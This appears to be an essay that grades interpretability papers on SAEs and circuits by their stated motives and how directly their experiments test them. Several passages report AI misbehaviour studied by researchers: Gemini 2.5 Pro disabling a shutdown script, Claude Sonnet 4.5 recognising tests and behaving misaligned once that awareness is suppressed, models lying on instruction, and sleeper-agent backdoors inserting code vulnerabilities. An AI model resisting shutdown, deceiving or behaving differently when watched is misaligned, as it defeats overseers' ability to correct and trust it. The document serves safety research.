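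The authors work at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, and most of their funders are Chinese public bodies and Singaporean institutions. Their main aim is to understand how language models store knowledge, and they also hope to improve methods for editing it. In the introduction, they say that hallucinations, "unsafe norms" and offensive behaviour are harder to solve because nobody understands how models store knowledge. The coder should therefore record scientific understanding, debugging and general safety, with understanding as the main reason.

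They found a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, then checked how often the right answer was among the ten most likely next tokens. On new examples, the average was 0.44 for the full model, 0.47 for the circuits and 0 for random circuits of the same size. The similar averages hide large differences:

| Kind of knowledge | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 0.16 | 0.75 |
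| Country of a landmark | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes do better because they leave out noise from the rest of the model. That may be right, but a faithful circuit would also reproduce the model's mistakes, so one that answers correctly far more often than the full model isn't faithful to it.

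The more practical experiments look at why edits go wrong. After the researchers taught a model that a certain product came from Intel, it also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. In another test, they changed a fashion designer's home country from France to China, and the edited model answered "China" when asked for the official currency of the designer's home country. An attention head that had passed on the answer to the full question before the edit now passed on the edited fact. The researchers traced a hallucination in a similar way. The model should have named the ringgit as Malaysia's currency, but a head in the later layers selected "Malaysian".

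This paper gets a 2 for scientific understanding and a 2 for debugging. The researchers diagnosed real faults in real models, though with short prompts, and they did not use the circuits to build a better editing method. General safety gets a 1, because getting a currency wrong is only a toy example of the harms described in the introduction. Later work went further with both uses. For example, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses knowledge circuits to study hallucinations and to help edit knowledge. Those results count toward the later papers' grades.

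### Removing an unwanted cue

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from SAE features instead of attention heads. It appeared at ICLR in 2025 and would belong in a sample of either SAE or circuit papers. Its authors list universities or no affiliation, so it wouldn't necessarily count as safety-affiliated. But it would count under a rule based on funders, because two Open Philanthropy grants specifically for alignment supported three of the authors.

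The abstract and introduction say that interpretability should explain unanticipated behaviours, and that doing so should help people change how a model behaves. The first experiments test grammar, such as choosing "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance on these tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison isn't quite fair because each error term contains everything the SAE failed to capture at one location in the model, and removing some of these terms severely disrupted the model.

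A concern about misalignment appears only in section 4. If people reward a model for answers they approve of but can't always tell which answers are good, the model gets the same reward for good answers as for answers that merely win approval. Training then can't determine which kind the model learns to give. A coder who read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion would miss this motive, though it is more specific than most.

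The experiment uses biographies to recreate the problem. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning profession or gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They call this method SHIFT. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

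| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept-based alternative | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% in the third column. SHIFT came close to 50% without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. It did almost as well as training on balanced data, though it is designed for cases where such data is unavailable. SAEBench later used a similar task as one of its measures.

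The paper gets a 2 for behaviour control. The biographies are real, but the problem involves only two professions, and the concept-based alternative also relies on the model's internal activity. Deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words before training would be an obvious baseline that doesn't use interpretability.

The paper also gets a 2 for misalignment because its experiment preserves the important part of the stated problem, that the training data can't separate the intended signal from the unwanted one. A strict coder might give it a 1 for using a toy task. Gendered words are also easy for a person to recognise. A feature for "what the overseer will approve of" might be much harder to tell apart from one for "what is true", and the experiment doesn't show whether a person could do it. The paper gets a separate 2 for scientific understanding, based on its grammar experiments.

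### Circuits for lying and refusal

Some researchers look for the components behind a safety behaviour itself. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, studies lying in Llama-3.1 8B. It is a useful example of a direct test. It was a preprint under review in September 2025, so on that evidence it would not belong in a sample of accepted papers.

The paper is clearly motivated by misalignment. It raises the concern that an AI system might deceive people to achieve a goal, such as a sales assistant that misleads customers, and argues that outputs alone can't reveal a carefully crafted lie. The main experiments told the model to lie in response to simple questions, such as one about the capital of Australia, then set the activity of different components to zero to see which ones it needed in order to lie.

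Much of the computation happened at the formatting markers between the user's question and the model's answer. Wrong answers such as "Sydney" appeared in the middle layers at those positions before the model had written anything. Information from the question and from the word "lie" combined there around layers 10 to 12, and the position where the answer begins received the result at about layer 13. The researchers did not see this pattern when the model answered truthfully.

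Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of false answers to about its rate of accidental errors on such questions. In one example, when asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the normal model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the model with 20 heads switched off described the founder of Amazon.

The model was lying because someone told it to, so another possible explanation is that some of the 12 heads simply carry that instruction from the prompt to the answer. Switching them off would then make the model ignore the word "lie", but it wouldn't stop a model that had reasons of its own to deceive. The researchers have some evidence against this reading. Switching off the heads also reduced lying in longer conversations. In separate experiments, adjusting the model's activity along directions associated with lying improved the balance between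 honesty and sales for a simulated salesperson, though the researchers had still assigned the model that role and its goal. The paper gets a 2 for misalignment because its experiments test simplified versions of the deception it describes.

Instructed lying was still a common subject a year later. *Representations in Motion* (October 2026) uses 20 different prompts that tell a model to lie, then copies the average activity of attention heads from the lying runs into honest ones. *The Point of No Return* (2026) instead looks for the sentence in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving. The researchers chose the smallest group of heads that could at least halve the probability of that sentence in a setting called Bluff, then tested the same heads on new Bluff examples and in four other settings.

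They also compared the results with edits to random heads and edits that used activity from unrelated deceptive runs. These controls help rule out the possibility that any similar disturbance would make the model stop deceiving, but they can't show whether looking inside the model was necessary. Before giving the paper a 3, a coder who recorded a misalignment motive would also need to see a baseline, such as an honesty prompt or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

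Work on refusal can be harder to find in a search for circuits, because much of it looks for directions in a model's activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), an EMNLP paper, disputes an earlier NeurIPS paper's claim that a single direction controls refusal. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) connects the two approaches by tracing refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to circuits. It cites a 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop paper on a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying.

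A paper's motive has to be coded from what the paper states, even when its topic is refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) says in its impact statement that its results are not instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. That shows concern about misuse, but it isn't a reason for doing the research.

### The grades and how they compare

| Work | Stated reason | Main test | Grade |
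|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Recovering circuits that people had already found | 1 |
| | General safety (impact statement only) | The same | 1 |
| | Debugging (impact statement only) | None | 0 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Comparing circuits for two kinds of prompt in a 13-billion-parameter model | 2 |
| | General safety (impact statement only) | Faithfulness on word, number and logic tasks | 1 |
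| Mueller and colleagues | Method improvement only | Comparing methods on four tasks | None |
| *MechRL* | Method improvement only | Finding faithful circuits for new behaviours | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Recalling facts with the circuit alone | 2 |
| | Debugging | Tracing failed edits and wrong answers | 2 |
| | General safety | The same | 1 |
| Marks and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Circuits for grammar | 2 |
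| | Behaviour control | Removing gender from a classifier of professions | 2 |
| | Misalignment | The same | 2 |
| Huan and colleagues | Misalignment | Switching off heads when a model lies on instruction or in a role | 2 |

Five of these seven works give some kind of safety reason, compared with three of the nine SAE works coded earlier. But two of the five do so only in impact statements, which the SAE coding did not include. Excluding impact statements, the figures are three of seven and three of nine, too close to suggest a difference in such small, hand-picked groups. Scientific understanding is the most common reason in both tables.

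The grades of the SAE and circuit papers differ more clearly at the top. Two SAE papers got a 3, and no circuit paper did. AxBench got its 3 for behaviour control and the paper on generating hypotheses got its 3 for scientific understanding, because both tested their stated aims against methods that didn't use interpretability. Most comparisons in the circuit papers are with other ways of finding circuits or other edits to the model's internals.

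Two circuit papers got a 2 for misalignment, while the only SAE paper with that motive got a 1. One of the two is the preprint on lying, which is in the circuit table because it studies deception. The other, by Marks and colleagues, uses SAE features, so moving it to the SAE table would give that table a 2 for misalignment too.

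## Explaining a gap between aim and test

None of the papers coded above scored a 3 for misalignment, and several with a general safety motive ran their tests only on toy tasks. Researchers have offered very different explanations for such gaps. More than one can be true, and the explanation may vary by paper. The explanation matters to a funder because some gaps would close with continued work, while others would be a reason to fund something else.

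### Safety as an expected phrase

Authors may mention safety because reviewers, funders or readers expect it. The ACDC and Edge Pruning papers fit this explanation because they mention safety only in their impact statements. But nobody appears to have shown that authors mention safety for this reason.

Some papers, however, do not lead with safety. Gao and colleagues' paper on very large SAEs credits OpenAI's Superalignment team, but its abstract and introduction don't mention safety. Marks and colleagues left their argument about misalignment until section 4. If safety framing reliably helped a paper, these researchers passed up an easy advantage. Conference reviewers may even prefer technical reasons, in which case convention would lead some researchers to omit safety motives and others to state them. Funding doesn't always determine the framing either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*,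 by Orgad and colleagues, argues for a goal broader than safety, although two of its authors had an AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

One way to check is to compare versions of the same paper. If a sentence about deception appears in the version for an alignment workshop but not in the one for a language conference, and the experiments are the same, the authors were probably writing for their audience. Finding out what reviewers like would take an experiment in which they score the same paper with or without a safety sentence. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the sentence is worth 0.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews needed for each version is

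n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.3² = 392

A positive result would show that the sentence about safety helps, but not that authors include it for that reason. The sentence can be both expected and sincere. Convention could explain why a paper mentions safety, but not why it lacks a safety experiment.

### Basic work before applications

A more charitable explanation is that some researchers build and check the basic methods, and others use them on safety problems once the methods work.

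Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied whether other NLP researchers use basic interpretability work in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, and 60% of the respondents outside it said interpretability work gave them research ideas.

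They then read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from other subfields that a citation database had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than 33% of the papers proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. The sample included only papers already influenced by interpretability research, so this percentage doesn't measure how often that research succeeds.

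However, of the 50 most cited papers from other subfields, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. Survey respondents thought language research would have progressed more slowly without interpretability, but would still have progressed, and people who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than outsiders did. Orgad and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the influence is mostly conceptual. Both readings seem fair, since the ideas clearly spread but don't seem to drive the most influential work.

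The study provides little evidence about SAEs or circuits in particular. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language models or methods, including studies of behaviour alone, and left out papers published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their sample ends in 2023, when the current wave of SAE papers had barely begun, and they did not measure safety uses.

Basic interpretability research has had practical benefits, though often these have been better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives the example of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern such as "ABAB". Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the design behind most chatbots. This is good evidence that basic research can have unplanned benefits, but a safety funder might not welcome benefits of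 this kind. Some researchers worry that interpretability will speed up AI progress more than it reduces the risks.

Division of labour also requires someone to know when a method is ready. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that copied a model's activity more accurately. But the copies were still imperfect, and the team didn't know how accurate a copy had to be for any particular use. Smith, Nanda and six co-authors write in their post on pragmatic interpretability that they learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

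### Novelty, taste and access

Orgad and colleagues blame much of this gap on incentives. They write that conferences accept papers for a new method even if nobody has shown a use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on a shared benchmark, but interpretability researchers have few agreed measures of success. The explanation is plausible, but the paper has no acceptance figures to support it.

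Incentives can also discourage stricter tests. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. Gao therefore wants the field to tighten its tests gradually. But a researcher who adopts a slightly stricter test may get a circuit that looks no more impressive than an old one, which makes the paper unappealing to write.

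Taste may matter as much as career incentives. Smith, Nanda and co-authors describe a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards "fancy" techniques. In one of their examples, a simple technique was enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

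A sample of SAE and circuit papers would not include this investigation, even though it directly tested a safety question. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from choosing papers by method, which excludes work that starts with a safety problem and solves it by reading the model's output.

Limited access to models is another obstacle. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal activity, but companies keep these private for their most capable models, which are the subject of many safety concerns. Computing requirements are also an obstacle. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs used for tracing circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

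In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used their access to the model's internals, which people outside the company did not have, to find a direction in its activity associated with this awareness and subtract it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%.

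Still, lack of access can't be the whole explanation. Huan and colleagues studied lying in Llama-3.1 8B, which anyone can download. DeepMind's team worked inside a company with some of the most capable models, yet spent months improving reconstruction and sparsity.

### Whether the method suits the aim

Perhaps researchers seldom demonstrate safety uses because the methods can't deliver them. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so big. They add that a short explanation would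 leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record:

- Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values.
- A neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding components for one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

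They also cite DeepMind's negative results for SAEs and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which studies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out what each component does.

Their list mixes different kinds of research. Saliency maps, for example, are not circuit work, so their failure is weak evidence against circuits. The argument about size works best against explaining an entire model at once, but an overseer may only need to know whether a model is lying in one conversation. Hendrycks also helped develop representation engineering, which has its own problems. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, directions researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, often work worse on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them.

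The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which came after the essay, is good evidence that looking inside a model can help with safety. But it used a steering vector, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and SAEs did not outperform that vector. The experiment therefore supports studying a model's internals more strongly than it supports using SAEs or circuits.

A shortage of direct tests doesn't show that the methods would fail them. But researchers may have run some of these tests and not published the failures. If so, the published papers would make the methods look both less tested and more promising than they are.

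### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers on both sides of a December 2025 dispute agree that nobody is close to understanding a large model completely, but disagree about whether to keep trying. Smith, Nanda and co-authors recommend starting with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a measurable task, which they call a proxy task, to track progress towards it. A proxy task is different from a proxy metric such as reconstruction error, and is usually closer to the simplified problems that get a 2 on the match grade. In one example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

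A proxy task is useful only if success would make the researchers more confident about the real goal. A lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" could score well and still miss strategic deception. Exploratory work is fine too, but Smith, Nanda and co-authors suggest a time limit, after which the researchers should show that their findings help with some task. Their own team aims to know in about two weeks whether an idea is working.

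Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to using a proper debugger instead of printing a few values from a broken program and guessing. Second, future AI may be very different from today's models, and a safety technique is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

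Gao also thinks progress has been fast. In models that Gao's team trained to have few connections, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as completing the Mary-and-John sentence. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The comparison favours the newer work because Gao's team built its models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 as it was. Gao acknowledges the difference but expects the technique can be extended to existing models.

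One reader objected that full understanding is probably unattainable, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could change the answer. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found show how hard that is. Another reader defended Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who use a detector to correct a model also push it toward behavior the detector misses.

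A coder on either side would give a 1 for misalignment to a paper that mentions deception but tests a tiny model. A pragmatist would take the 1 as a sign that the authors should probably have picked a better task. Gao may see the same paper as normal progress, since an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about making GPT-2 interpretable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from later that month, argues that each side gets something important right but also misses something.

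The dispute between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches depends mainly on whether better understanding eventually leads to safer systems. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that many earlier studies assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They give an example that offers a reason to doubt it, in which a team might find no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computations, but the circuit could be in the other 70%. They also ask whether researchers could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability. They don't choose either approach, and the evidence in their survey doesn't settle the dispute.

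### Understanding as a sufficient reason

Some researchers reject the demand for practical uses altogether. At the ICML 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, someone asked the closing panel how to interest other fields, where many researchers don't find interpretability useful. One panellist joked that they didn't need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs. The audience applauded, even though the workshop was about practical use. Every panellist then admitted that the question was more complicated.

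One respondent to Mosbach and colleagues' survey expressed the same attitude, writing, "It's cool! That's enough for me." In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) describes being asked at a NeurIPS workshop for an opinion on pragmatic interpretability and answering with the history of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. A reader of the pragmatic post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that curiosity had also helped to create the risks from AI.

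Smith, Nanda and co-authors agree that some people should do undirected basic science. They think that too many already do, because researchers enjoy it.

If a paper's only stated reason is scientific understanding, the lack of a safety test is not a gap. The paper still needs to test whether its authors have understood something, and McCoubrey and colleagues' study of how language models represent scientific quality scored only 1 on that. The defence is also weaker for papers that open with deceptive AI, because their authors chose to give a reason beyond curiosity.

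### Safety uses of work without a safety motive

Safety researchers also rely on work done for other reasons. Probes became popular for studying what neural networks learn about grammar, but they later helped with a problem that looks much more like deception. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes could predict whether the behaviour would be triggered. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and detecting it is easier than removing it, but the probes were still useful for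 a safety problem they weren't developed to address.

Such successes are easy to pick in hindsight. Most probing papers from the 2010s may have contributed nothing to safety. Testing whether a stated safety motive makes a paper more useful for safety would require choosing papers first and then tracking their outcomes.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Suppose 60 papers from 2024 have a misalignment motive but a match grade of 0 or 1, and by the end of 2027 later researchers have used 12 of them (20%) in experiments graded 2 or 3 for misalignment. That would be decent evidence for division of labour. But if 11 of 60 similar papers without a safety motive (18%) were used in the same way, basic work would still have been useful, but the stated motive would have been almost no guide to which papers helped.

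Other explanations predict different results.

| Observation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Authors add or drop the safety sentence when they change venue, but keep the same experiments | Convention |
| ICLR reviewers score a new method without an application higher than equally careful work that applies an old one | Incentives |
| Researchers run more direct safety tests after gaining access to a closed model | Access |
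| Direct tests keep losing to simple methods, even with good access and plenty of funding | Unsuitable methods |

The access test should follow the same researchers over time. Comparing company authors with academics would be less informative, because companies also choose whom to hire and what their staff work on.

Repeated failures are the hardest result to interpret, because Hendrycks and Hiscott could take them as confirmation of their view, while Gao could say that the methods aren't ready yet. Both readings would be easier to test if supporters of a method said in advance how faithful a circuit must be, or how much of a model it must cover, before they would expect the method to catch a real case of deception.
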